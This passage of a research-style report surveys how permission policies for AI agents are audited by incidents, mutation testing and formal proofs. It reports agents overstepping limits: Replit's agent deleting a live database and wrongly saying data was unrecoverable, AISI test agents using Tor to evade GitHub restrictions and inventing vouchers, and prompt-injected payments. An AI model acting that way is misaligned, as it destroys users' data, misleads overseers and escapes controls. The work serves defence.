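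Replit's repair fits that reading. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones (Fortune, 2025). Replit's current documentation says that the agent can't modify the live database, though for most apps it can view a read-only copy of the live data. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. When a user publishes an app, the agent's structural changes to the development database, such as deleting a column, also apply to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so this route now has a check, but its effectiveness depends on whether the user reads the warning.

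The agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause. It told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. But it also told him he couldn't recover the data, and he then recovered it.

People can agree that the permissions were wrong and still disagree about the cause. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon denied this and blamed a misconfigured role, saying the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. A senior Amazon employee had told the Financial Times that two recent outages were related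 to AI, but Amazon says the second never happened.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that blames the user's settings. But if an agent did cause the interruption, both the permission and the agent's decision to use it contributed. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. Its short statement doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this corrected a loose policy or added a missing check.

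### Why these cases can't give a rate

The Claude Code flaw is one well-documented case, which is enough to prove that a working approval gate can let secrets out because of its allowlist. Estimating how often this happens would also require a count of the deployments in which it didn't, and nobody has that count.

The eleven attacks are particularly unsuitable for estimating how often each kind of failure occurs. Ten come from a single security blog, Embrace The Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation. Its author looks for prompt injection in well-known products, so a collection drawn mostly from the blog will contain many prompt injections and few accidents like the one at SaaStr. The counts of seven, two and two in the sorted table show only that all three kinds of failure occur.

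AISI's report is unusual because it does give a total. Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. That average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The test also had open internet access, filters turned off and some faulty task prompts, so the 8% figure can't be generalised far beyond it. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

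Incident reports also probably undercount cases in which a check permitted the harm, though nobody can say by how much. A blocked action leaves a refusal in the log, and an attempt to get around a control may set off an alarm, but an action that the policy allows looks like ordinary work. AISI discovered its incident because monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the open-source project. If GitHub's rules had been looser, the agent might not have had a reason to use Tor, and AISI might have discovered the incident later.

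Collections of incident reports can add errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor of AI incidents, whose entries don't represent its official views. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which has an AI-generated summary, says the deletion led to permanent data loss, but SaaStr got its data back. A researcher who used such entries to grade incidents by severity would have misclassified this one.

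### Hindsight and the policy that was always wrong

Once something has gone wrong, it is very easy to blame the policy. Suppose a gate works correctly and the agent still carries out a harmful action a. The gate allowed it, so a ∈ P, and the host didn't want it, so a ∉ I. Together these give

a ∈ P \ I.

If the gate worked and harm still occurred, the policy was over-permissive by definition, whatever the action was and however unlikely it had seemed. Blaming the incident on a bad policy then adds no information.

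Fair criticism of the policy's author depends on whether a careful reviewer could have found the fault beforehand and how much inconvenience a tighter rule would have caused. The Claude Code allowlist does badly on both counts. The researcher found the problem by examining the listed commands, without an earlier theft as a clue, and the proposed change would have given users a few more prompts. Replit also had little excuse, since giving an experimental agent write access to live data is an obvious risk. SaaStr is harder to blame because it didn't know that the two databases were the same.

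AISI's decision is harder to judge. Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters, but he said this after reading what the agents had done. AISI says that it didn't anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity, and that such settings had been common practice in frontier evaluations. Restricting access would also have made the tests less realistic, because a human attacker can use the whole internet. However, AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to build them. Before the test, a reviewer could reasonably have asked why this one needed an exception, even if nobody could have predicted that an agent would invent people to vouch for its code.

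## Auditing a policy by testing it

A reviewer can test a policy to look for faults like the one in Claude Code's allowlist before an incident occurs. *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) describes the basic procedure, in which a tester sends a request to the component that applies the policy and compares its decision with the one the policy's author wanted.

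### Cases, expected decisions and an observer

A test case for an agent consists of a proposed action and the situation in which the agent proposes it. The situation matters because whether an action is acceptable can depend on what happened earlier, as with the payment gate's running total.

Each case also needs an expected decision, which has to come from someone who knows what the host wants. If the tester copies it from the policy, the test will pass however bad the policy is. Each expected decision places one action inside or outside I. Nobody can list all of I, but someone in the accounts department can usually say whether the company would want a particular payment.

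The tester also has to observe what the agent did. A gate's log records only decisions, so Singh and Srinivasa counted the requests that reached outside services. An agent's replies can also mislead. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking agent that asked a customer for a missing departure city while calling the search tool without that required field. The faulty call was visible only in the record of tool calls.

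Mishra and colleagues trained a small language model to play a customer and provoke an agent into breaking its 20 rules. This tests whether the agent obeys its rules, not whether the rules are good, but it shows how much an unreliable judge can distort the results. During training, another language model judged whether the agent had broken four of the rules. On 208 examples, this judge agreed with two human annotators only 39.6% of the time. One of the four rules required the agent to get confirmation before changing a booking. While one version of the simulated customer was being trained, the violations of this rule that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but an ordinary program that checked the same rule confirmed none of them.

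### Planting faults to test the tests

If a policy passes all its tests, either the policy is good or the tests are weak. One way to tell is to measure how many of the policy's rules the tests reach, but a test can reach a rule without detecting a mistake in it. Suppose the payment gate allows any transfer under 500, and a tester checks that it allows 100 and denies 10,000. Both tests reach the rule, but they would pass even if someone had typed 5,000 instead of 500. A third test, with a transfer of 600, would reveal the typo.

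Mutation testing looks for such weaknesses systematically. A program makes many copies of the policy, called mutants, each with one small planted fault. It then runs every test on the original and on each mutant. If any decision differs, the tests have "killed" that mutant. Some changes alter the text of a policy without altering any decision, so no test could detect them. Leaving those out gives

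mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original.

Martin and Xie applied the method to access-control policies. One of their examples has two rules. The first denies three named users access to a resource, and the second allows everyone else. Reversing the effect of each rule in turn produces two mutants. A request from one of the three users kills the first mutant, because the original denies it and the mutant allows it. Only a request from someone else can kill the second mutant, because the first rule still denies the three named users.

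*Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes a way to plant a fault in a policy by adding a rule, to see whether the tests exercise the policy's default for requests that no rule mentions. This kind of mutant is especially relevant to agents.

A mutation score also depends on which faults the tester plants. *Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a checker for access-control policies that language models had extracted from written documents. The checker caught 99.7% of 918 mutants, including all 438 with a structural fault that would wrongly grant access. But it caught only 37.7% of the faults that widened access in a plausible way. For example, a rule that gives all hospital staff a permission meant for doctors looks like any other rule. Policy authors probably make plausible mistakes more often than malformed ones, so the lower figure may better reflect how the checker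 would perform in practice.

A perfect mutation score measures only the tests, so the policy may still be flawed. The original payment gate had no cumulative limit, so a tester couldn't create a mutant by deleting one. The tester could kill every mutant of the 500 limit without noticing that the limit doesn't cover repeated transfers. To find that fault, the tester would need to include a case with several transfers and expect the gate to refuse the later ones.

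### A command gate with a perfect score

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) uses mutation testing on a gate for Linux commands. One component turns each command into a structured action that lists the program, its arguments and the files it would affect. The gate then returns allow, ask or deny, relying heavily on zones, which are groups of directories with different levels of protection.

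Jing fixed 61 test cases and their expected decisions in advance. The gate decided all 61 correctly in each of two rounds. Jing then planted 50 faults, one at a time, in the gate's rules and the code that applies them. A larger set of tests, which included the original 61, caught 46 of the faults and missed four:

| Planted fault | Why the tests missed it |
|---|---|
| The list of privileged tools omits `su`, which runs commands as another user | No case depended on `su` being on the list |
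| Where one zone lies inside another, the gate applies the outer zone's rule | No case had a file for which this changed the answer |
| The gate doesn't follow symbolic links, which redirect one path to another, in the paths a request declares | No request declared such a path |
| The gate ignores whether a wildcard has expanded and looks only at the number of targets | The result depended on which files were on the test machine |

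A surviving mutant gives the same answers as the real gate on every test, so all four faulty gates would also have scored 61 out of 61, including the one that omitted `su`. The mutation test showed what the test set was missing, and for the first three faults the remedy is to add a case.

The fourth fault shows that the mutation score also depends on the test machine. Deleting one decoy file raised the score from 92% to 94%, though neither the gate nor the tests had changed.

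### Comparing reasons as well as verdicts

In an earlier round, Jing compared only the gate's verdicts. Six planted faults changed the gate's reason but not its verdict, so the tests missed them. When Jing compared the reasons too, the tests caught five of the six.

A policy that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason can still cause problems. Suppose two rules forbid the same command and a fault disables one of them. The other rule still blocks the command, so a test that checks only verdicts passes. The fault does no harm until somebody relaxes the working rule, which lets the command through.

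Jing found a similar dependence by accident. One cautious rule sent every command without an identifiable target file to a person for review. When Jing relaxed it for commands that only print text, one test case, a recursive delete, was allowed instead of sent to review. A stray space in the command had prevented the first component from identifying the target, and the cautious rule had compensated for that error. Jing added a condition that kept the rule in force whenever any argument looked like a path, and the delete went back to review.

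### Cases from another system

The gate did less well on cases that Jing had not fixed for it. Of 313 cases from an earlier Windows benchmark, 216 had a Linux version. Judged by the benchmark's expected results, the gate wrongly allowed 30 of these, although Jing had predicted that it would wrongly allow none.

Twenty of the 30 were faults in the test cases. In 11, the attack was inside a document or script that the test left out, and in 9 the translation had moved a protected file into the agent's working area. The other 10 came from a difference in policy. The Windows system protected certain directories by name, such as those that hold a project's version history, while the Linux gate checked only the zone. Whether the gate was wrong in those 10 cases depends on whether the host needs those directories protected.

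Another mistake invalidated a whole round of tests. One of the gate's rules compares the files a request declares with the files the command would affect. Jing had generated the declarations from the commands, so the two always matched and the rule could never fire. The results looked normal, and Jing discovered the problem only by checking how the cases had been made.

### From decisions to effects

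Jing also tested whether the gate changed what happened on the machine, using 57 harmful scripts and 8 harmless ones. Jing recorded the state of decoy files before and after each script ran. Without the gate, 25 of the harmful scripts had an effect that the policy forbids. With the gate, none did, and all 8 harmless scripts still ran.

The other 32 harmful scripts had no recorded effect even without the gate, so the reduction from 25 to zero measures the gate's contribution. Two scripts attacked the experiment's own log, and without the gate one of them erased 47 rows of earlier results. The experiment recorded that script as having no effect because the decoys didn't include the log's directory.

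These results came from stopping only the commands that the gate denied. When Jing also stopped those marked "ask", all 8 harmless scripts failed, because the gate required human review of things like comment lines. With comments and other wrapping removed before the check, the stricter setting stopped the same 57 harmful scripts and none of the harmless ones.

Jing also applied the same policy with AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can use. AppArmor still allowed 8 of the 25 harmful effects, partly because permission to write in an area also allows a program to destroy what is there. So the same intentions can produce a different P when the enforcement mechanism has a coarser language.

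The experiment has several limits. The gate checks commands for their effects on files, so it can miss an action whose only effect is a network request. It also checks each command separately, so it misses any setting that one command changes for the next. Jing alone wrote the rules, test cases and planted faults, and acknowledges that all three may share a blind spot. Jing also acknowledges that fixing the cases in advance prevents later tuning but doesn't make them independent. If Jing had never thought of `su`, there would have been no rule or test for it, and no planted fault to expose the missing test.

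### Removing one permission at a time

A tester can also check whether an agent needs a permission at all. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for repository rules, the plain-language instruction files that coding agents read. These files can request more access than a task requires, particularly if an attacker has edited them.

In their example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function. The rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer first, using the file-transfer program `scp`. Aletheia handles this in four steps:

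1. A language model translates the instruction into three formal permissions: read the archive, run `scp`, and connect to the other computer.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that grants all three, along with the basic access that any such task needs.
3. For each permission, the agent repeats the task from the same starting files in a new sandbox that lacks only that permission. It still sees the instruction to upload.
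4. The same functional tests check the finished program after every run.

Let C be the full sandbox, C₋ₚ the sandbox without permission p, and A the set of operations that a sandbox allows. Aletheia counts p as unnecessary if the finished program passes its tests in both sandboxes and

A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C),

which means that removing p took away some real access. Without this condition, overlapping permissions would give false results. If the rule file also asked to read the whole project directory, for example, the agent could still read the archive after losing the specific permission for it. A successful run would then show nothing about whether it needed the archive.

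The functional tests must not come from the rule file. Otherwise, an attacker could write in that file that a task is complete only after the upload, and the malicious permission would count as necessary.

Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files in its evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per harmless file. But every run used the same model and the same task, renaming one function. That task requires almost no access beyond permission to edit a file, so nearly any extra access an attacker requests will be unnecessary. Attacks would probably be harder to distinguish from harmless files if the task involved downloading packages or publishing a release.

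When Aletheia flags a permission as unnecessary, that applies only to the task tested. Renaming a function doesn't require permission to publish documentation, but the team may want that permission for other work. A host also can't safely remove every flagged permission at once. If an agent has two editing tools, it can do without either one, but not without both. A failed run is weak evidence that a removed permission was needed, because the agent may have failed for some other reason.

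The more serious limitation is that a permission can be necessary and still dangerous. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to send money, so this test would keep that permission, and an attacker could still exploit it with a forged invoice. Removing permissions one at a time can shrink P by eliminating those the agent doesn't need, but a necessary permission needs conditions on how the agent uses it.

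### A checklist for necessary permissions

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a checklist for setting such conditions. The checklist applies to each "sink", a point where an agent's request takes effect, such as a payment service or a file system.

| Item | What an auditor checks | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | The policy classifies every field that can select, authorise or change the action | The payee is protected but the amount isn't |
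| Release scopes | A value from untrusted text may fill only one named field | A file path from an error log also determines which command runs |
| Validators | A trusted program checks the value, or the effect the sink will produce | A code change has the right format but turns off the project's tests |
| Permission to act | The call may happen now, and as many times as requested | Planted text makes the agent repeat a payment |
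| Bypass checks | No other route leads to the same effect | A package's installation script writes files without passing the gate |

The same text can be acceptable in one field and not in another. An agent may copy the word "approved" from an error log into a comment, but not into the field that records whether a manager has approved the action. If another agent later reads the comment, the policy must treat it as untrusted again.

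The checklist's bypass checks test complete mediation, while its other items mostly concern the policy. Those items prompt an auditor to ask about every field, which would have revealed that AgentCap's payment rule left the amount unprotected. But the checklist doesn't determine how large a payment should be.

Santos-Grueiro applied the checklist to policies for 24 sinks with 149 fields. The audit produced 18 findings, half of them high severity. They included text slots that accepted too much, values with no stated destination, and approvals expressed in ordinary language. The final policies had no problems serious enough to block their use. Because the policies came from the same project as the checklist, the audit shows that a systematic review can find mistakes even in a specialist's own work. It does not show how many mistakes such a review would miss in policies written by someone else.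 Santos-Grueiro says that independently written policies still need their own review.

Passing the gate doesn't mean the work is good. In a separate check of 40 tasks, all 40 passed the gate properly, but 11 needed a person to review the result, for reasons such as a missing test or an installation script that nobody had examined.

### Who should write the cases

Someone who forgets a rule when writing a policy will usually forget the test for it too. *ToolGuardian* tests its policy on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single tool call and 8 with several steps. Three versions of the policy, written as logical rules, ordinary code and instructions to a language model, decided every scenario correctly. The paper acknowledges that the scenarios were designed together with the rules, so the perfect scores show mainly that each version did what its designers had specified.

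The paper is more informative about what happens when rules are missing. Its authors removed some from the ordinary-code version and ran the same scenarios:

| Policy | Single-call scenarios correct | Multi-step scenarios correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12/12 | 8/8 |
| Without rules about combined actions | 12/12 | 4/8 |
| Simplified further | 10/12 | 2/8 |

An author who had never thought about combinations of actions would have written a policy matching the second row, and probably only single-call tests. The policy would have passed 12 out of 12, and the tests would not have revealed that the agent could read a customer database with one tool and post the records to an outside service with another.

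A deterministic gate can still be wrong, so *ToolGuardian* recommends mutation tests and independently written scenarios. Mutation testing finds rules that the tests don't check. A second author writing scenarios may think of a rule that the policy lacks, especially if they know the host's business and the tools but haven't read the policy, since reading it would suggest the cases it already covers.

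Outside testers can't replace the people who built the system, though. Jing's own specialised tests found three defects that the 313 Windows cases missed. In one, the gate returned opposite results for the same request depending on whether it arrived as a command or as structured data. A tester who didn't know there were two routes would have had no reason to compare them.

An automated tester can find cases that neither group thought of. In the flight-booking tests, a fixed set of scripted conversations exposed violations of 1 of the agent's 20 rules, while the best of the trained testers exposed violations of 11 under the corrected scoring. The scripts matched that only when an expert supplied the trigger for each rule in advance. Even the trained testers rarely got the agent to make or change a booking, so several of the most serious rules went untested. Mishra and colleagues also had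 to write the 20 rules and a check for each before training began, so the testers had no reward for discovering that a rule was missing.

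## Auditing a policy by proof, and deriving it from written rules

A proof can cover every sequence of actions a policy allows, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. For a proof, somebody first has to state what must never happen. An auditor can write this as an invariant, a condition that must hold after every action, and then look for either a proof that no allowed sequence breaks it or a counterexample, a sequence that does.

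### Proving that secret data stays out of reach

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built such a check for coding agents that run shell commands. Their system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records which files and network addresses it touches, and translates these accesses into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. It keeps the command's effects only if the policy allows every one of these actions. Labels follow the data, so if the agent copies a sensitive inventory into a status report, the system blocks the report's upload, even if it allowed the same upload a minute earlier.

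The policy in their tests has 24 rules, plus lists of exempt paths and hosts. It uses four levels of confidentiality: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. The agent's taint is the most restrictive label on anything that has entered its context. One query about the policy takes two lines:

- *Assume:* the taint is at most Sensitive.
- *Bad:* the taint is not at most Sensitive.

This asks whether an agent that starts without secret data can ever obtain any. Only two of the 11 actions can raise the taint: reading a file and receiving data from the network. Either one changes the taint from T to T ⊔ ℓ, where ℓ is the label of the new data. The policy has a rule for each, and both rules require ℓ ⊑ Sensitive. By the definition of a join,

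T ⊑ Sensitive and ℓ ⊑ Sensitive together imply T ⊔ ℓ ⊑ Sensitive.

The condition holds at the start and every allowed action preserves it, so it holds after any number of allowed actions. Without the rule about network data, the agent could violate the condition in one step by receiving a reply from a host labelled Secret.

A language model writes the proofs and proposes the counterexamples. Lean, the proof checker, verifies them, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false proof. If the model finds neither within its search budget, the question remains unresolved. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for their policy, including that secret data never leaves the local machine or network and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing untrusted data.

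All of this depends on the labels and lists that the host supplies. One invariant restricts the agent to contacting local hosts, the application's own services and hosts declared for the task. By default, the declared list contains only "*", which matches every host, so the invariant excludes nothing until someone narrows the list. The policy's printed excerpt also labels `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps hashed passwords, as Internal, and the rules let Internal data go to any declared host that isn't blocked. Unless another setting raises that label, an agent with administrator rights could upload the file to an unknown host while all seven theorems still held.

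In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, the policy stopped all 344 attacks within the system's scope and blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). The team had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar tasks. During refinement, a language model proposed changes to stop the policy blocking ordinary work. The invariants had to be proved again after each round, which limits the usual tendency for rules to become looser.

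Some attacks break no invariant of this kind. For example, an agent may plant a fault in source code it has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues judged that in 28.2% of trajectories from one benchmark and 22.1% from the other, only a model reading the content could have recognised what the agent was doing.

### A model proposes rules and a solver checks them

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, also let a language model write the policy. Their gate describes each proposed tool call with a record that has fixed fields, such as whether the task permits the tool, whether the action sends anything out, and where each argument came from. The policy takes shape in a loop:

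1. A model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, harmless tasks and recorded attacks.
2. Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, looks for a record r and a decision v that fit the rules but break a safety assertion A:

   ∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

3. If Z3 finds such a pair, the model revises the rules. If none exists, the rules pass.
4. An administrator reviews the rules before deployment.

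Suppose the assertion is that the agent never emails an address that came from untrusted text. Z3 might return a record in which the task permits email, the address came from a web page, and the decision is "allow". An administrator could see from this record which rule is missing.

Each field has a finite list of possible values, so the solver can rule out a violation in any record, but it can't check whether the record describes the call correctly. At run time, a language model fills in some fields, including where an argument came from. If it classifies an attacker's account number as one the user gave, the gate may allow the payment without contradicting the proof. The paper lists the rules and the fields but not the assertions, so readers can't tell how much the proof rules out.

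A policy that passes the solver may still not be useful. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, one model completed 76.7% of tasks without any defence and 60.0% under rules refined on other attack cases from the same benchmark. Under rules refined on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, but the model completed only 10.0% of tasks. An assertion that only forbids actions can't detect an increase in I minus P.

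### Comparing two versions of a policy

Hosts keep changing their policies and may want to know whether a change will break existing work or permit something harmful. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that these two questions need separate checks. The policies in the paper contain permissions that the agent can use up.

In their example, an agent may delete A once and B once. The policy lists a permission to delete B once, then a permission to delete A once. The gate counts each call against the first listed permission that covers it and still has uses left. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either A or B.

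| Agent's calls | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| Delete A, then B | Both allowed | B refused |
| Delete A, then A again | Second call refused | Both allowed |

Under the widened policy, deleting A uses up the first permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The broader wording therefore removes a wanted sequence from P and adds an unwanted one. The earlier point that tightening is monotonic applies to the set of sequences a policy allows, and a host can't always tell from the wording of two policies which one allows more.

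A revision preserves existing work if every sequence the old policy allowed is still allowed:

P_old ⊆ P_new.

To prove that the new policy accepts every sequence of calls the old one accepts, regardless of length, Agenra pairs the usage counters of the two versions. The starting counters must form a pair. Whenever the old policy accepts a call, the new one must accept it too, and the updated counters must again form a pair. A Python program proposes the pairing and Lean checks it. For some common changes, such as raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list, a general theorem guarantees that a pairing exists.

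Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test this. A separate program that explored every allowed sequence found that 21 preserved existing work and 30 didn't. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. The team chose the revisions, so the result doesn't show how many real changes Agenra could certify.

### Four certified changes that allowed forbidden actions

The host in the deletion example forbids deleting A twice, deleting B twice, or deleting C at all. In a smaller experiment based on this example, four changed policies met the checked condition but still allowed a forbidden sequence.

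| Change to the original policy | Required workflows kept | What the agent can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Add another permission for A at the end | 6 of 6 | Delete A twice |
| Raise the limit for B | 6 of 6 | Delete B twice |
| Widen the permission for A to cover C | 6 of 6 | Delete C |
| Add a permission for C at the end | 6 of 6 | Delete C |

The checker correctly applied the condition P_old ⊆ P_new, which requires the new policy to allow everything the old one allows but sets no upper limit. Safety requires P_new ⊆ I. A host that saw only "certified" beside a revision could easily confuse the two conditions.

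The same thing happened in a more realistic application, where an agent may email the public part of a report to Alice once. Raising the limit on address lookups from one to two passed the check and let the agent confirm Alice's address. Raising the limit on emails from one to two also passed, but it allowed a second email if a reviewer approved it.

### Searching for violations and replaying them

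To check safety, Agenra searches sequences of calls up to a chosen length for a forbidden sequence and, separately, for a useful one. If it finds neither, it reports the policy as "vacuous" instead of safe, since the policy may be safe only because it blocks everything. For the report application, the search found no useful sequence of four or five events, but found one of six.

The search uses a model of what each tool might return, and the model could be wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore replay each violation with the same arguments on working tools, and report it only if the results match. These tools are local programs that read and write JSON files and SQLite databases, not live email or payment services. A replay can expose a false alarm, but it can't reveal a violation that the model of the tools left out.

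One case came from Dyad, an open-source app builder that had raised its agent's limit on free messages from five to ten. Agenra certified the change. When the team ran Dyad's own code, the limits matched for successful messages. But Dyad restores the allowance when a message fails and resets the limit after a time, and the model includes neither rule. The certificate therefore applies only to successful messages sent one after another within a single period.

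The search also takes much longer as the sequences grow. In the report application, searching sequences of up to six events took 66,575 steps and less than a second, while searching up to eight events took 12.3 million steps and about two and a half minutes. Checking a revision by proof takes about a tenth of a second, because the proof doesn't list the sequences.

The team also used the search on 67 mutants, policies with one planted change each:

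| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Allowed a forbidden sequence | 5 |
| Lost useful work | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
| Same verdicts as before | 31 |
| Rejected when the program read the policy | 7 |

A syntax check would have caught only the 7 of 67 changes that made the policy unreadable to the program, and would have missed all seven over-permissive ones. The 31 changes that left the verdicts the same aren't necessarily harmless. The search checks only whether at least one forbidden sequence and at least one useful one exist, so a mutant that loses one of several ways to finish a job can get the same verdicts as the original. As in any mutation test, the proportions depend on which changes the team planted.

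### Compiling a written policy into rules

Many organisations already have written rules, and a language model can translate them into a form that a gate can enforce. An early measurement came in 2025 from AgentSpec, a rule language for agents. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that model-written AgentSpec rules for embodied agents, such as household robots, had 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. The rules were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed 29% of what they should have caught.

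NOMOS is a newer system for customer-service and office agents. A model matches each sentence of the policy to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools it should govern, and it does this five times. An ordinary program compares each candidate rule with the tool descriptions, and then the system keeps the rules that win a majority vote.

That program found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules (37%) for an airline and 7 of 53 (13%) for a shop. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate a customer before doing anything else. The model turned this requirement into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. In a separate trial without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not have worked.

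Structural checks like these can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy told agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model produced a rule that passed every structural check but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught the problem by applying the rules to recorded conversations in which an agent without the gate had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition would have refused none of the 44 calls to a tool for restoring a phone line, so the team could remove it from the payment tool and keep it on the phone-line tool.

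Replaying successful conversations reveals rules that block too much, because those conversations show roughly what the host wanted. The replay does not detect rules that permit too much, since they refuse nothing in those conversations.

### When the policy and its check share a mistake

A subtler error got through the replay. The airline's policy prohibits modifying basic economy flights but lets customers change cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both kinds of change because one tool handles both. At least four refusals in a sample blocked cabin changes that the policy allowed.

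Yu and colleagues had also written a reference set of rules by hand to measure the gate independently. These rules agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals for the airline, including the mistaken ones, because the team had made the same error when writing them. The team found the mistake only after another model judged the refusals and they compared its objections with the policy and the recorded facts.

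Missing rules are just as hard to see. The gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the rules from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 27.7% to 3.3% for the shop. An audit then found that the reference set used to measure violations lacked two of the shop's rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Adding them raised the shop's figures to 30.8% without the gate and 6.9% with it. The gate hadn't changed, but its policy lacked the same two rules, and these gaps accounted for 21 of the 40 violations it let through.

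Dropping a qualification can have the same effect as dropping a whole rule. Suppose a hospital's policy says that the assigned nurse may read a patient's chart, and a model translates this as "any nurse may read the chart". The translated rule names a real tool with the right arguments and conflicts with no other rule. Replaying past work reveals no problem either, because every assigned nurse can still do their job. But P now includes every nurse reading every chart. Habib and colleagues' checker mostly missed plausible faults of this kind.

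An invariant would expose the error. If the auditor states that no nurse may read the chart of a patient not assigned to them, a solver can return a nurse and a patient for whom the policy violates that invariant. But nobody can write the invariant or the correct rule if the gate's records contain only job titles and not patient assignments.

### High block rates and unmeasured usefulness

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, Amazon's policy language. One model wrote the Cedar rules, Cedar's tools checked them for syntax errors, conflicts and rules with no effect, and other models judged whether they matched the original text. An earlier team had hand-coded only 23 of the 88 rules.

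The new rules cover more of the policy, but in recordings of ordinary tasks they also stopped 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues interpret the high block rate as evidence of better coverage, but an overly strict policy would also produce one. They didn't measure how many tasks an agent could finish under the rules.

The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, which is reasonable in a hospital. A live agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, but a recorded one can't, so its runs stay blocked. The recordings therefore can't show whether the policy is too strict. Some rules also came from the earlier team's software instead of the written policy, so the block rate doesn't measure the translation alone.

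### Who checks the invariant?

Somebody has to write the invariant too, and can get it wrong. Let B be the set of action sequences that the invariant forbids. A successful proof shows that

P ∩ B = ∅.

The host wants the policy to permit only sequences it intends (P ⊆ I). The proof guarantees this only if B, the set of sequences it rules out, contains every unwanted sequence. An author who could write that B could also write I.

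The proof still helps, because the invariant is usually much easier to review than the policy. Most people could decide whether they want secret data kept out of the agent's context, but few could read 24 interacting rules with their exceptions and be sure that no path leads to secret data. The invariant can also stay the same while the rules change, so a host can repeat the proof after every edit.

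An invariant also lets its author name a harm without foreseeing how an attacker would cause it. The author of the payment gate in the first section didn't think of repeated transfers, but an accountant could easily have written that no new payee should receive more than 500 in a day, and a search would have returned two transfers of 490. This kind of check misses a mistake only if the mistake is in both the policy and the invariant.

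Some invariants partly depend on the policy they are meant to check. One of Tether's invariants is that the agent can't change protected system files, except those that the policy exempts. If the policy's author exempts the wrong file, the invariant exempts it too, and the proof still succeeds. A reviewer therefore has to read the list of exemptions as well as the invariant.

In Agenra's report application, the policy and the invariant, or safety condition, had the same gap. The original policy let the agent send Alice any public text, not just the public part of the report. Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the email's text must come from the step that removes private fields, and the invariant required the same. But neither restricted what could go into that step, so an agent could have put an attacker's text through it and sent Alice the result. The search reported the policy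 as safe up to the chosen length because this email wasn't among the harms it checked for. Someone had to notice the gap before the team could describe a further rule that closes it.

The approach fails when the host's intent depends on something that neither the rules nor the records mention. In NOMOS's banking tests, the policy allowed payments to anyone the user had named or had paid before. No attack achieved its goal by the benchmark's scoring, but with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, injected instructions caused payments to people in the user's payment history in 11 of 140 tests. The simulated losses totalled $41,250, including $40,000 sent in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

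A proof that the agent pays only known or named recipients would have held throughout. To exclude these payments, the policy would have to tie each payment to a specific request for it. Yu and colleagues suggest such a rule but haven't tested it. The rule would need a reliable record of what the user asked for, which a request such as "pay the bill in this file" doesn't fully provide.
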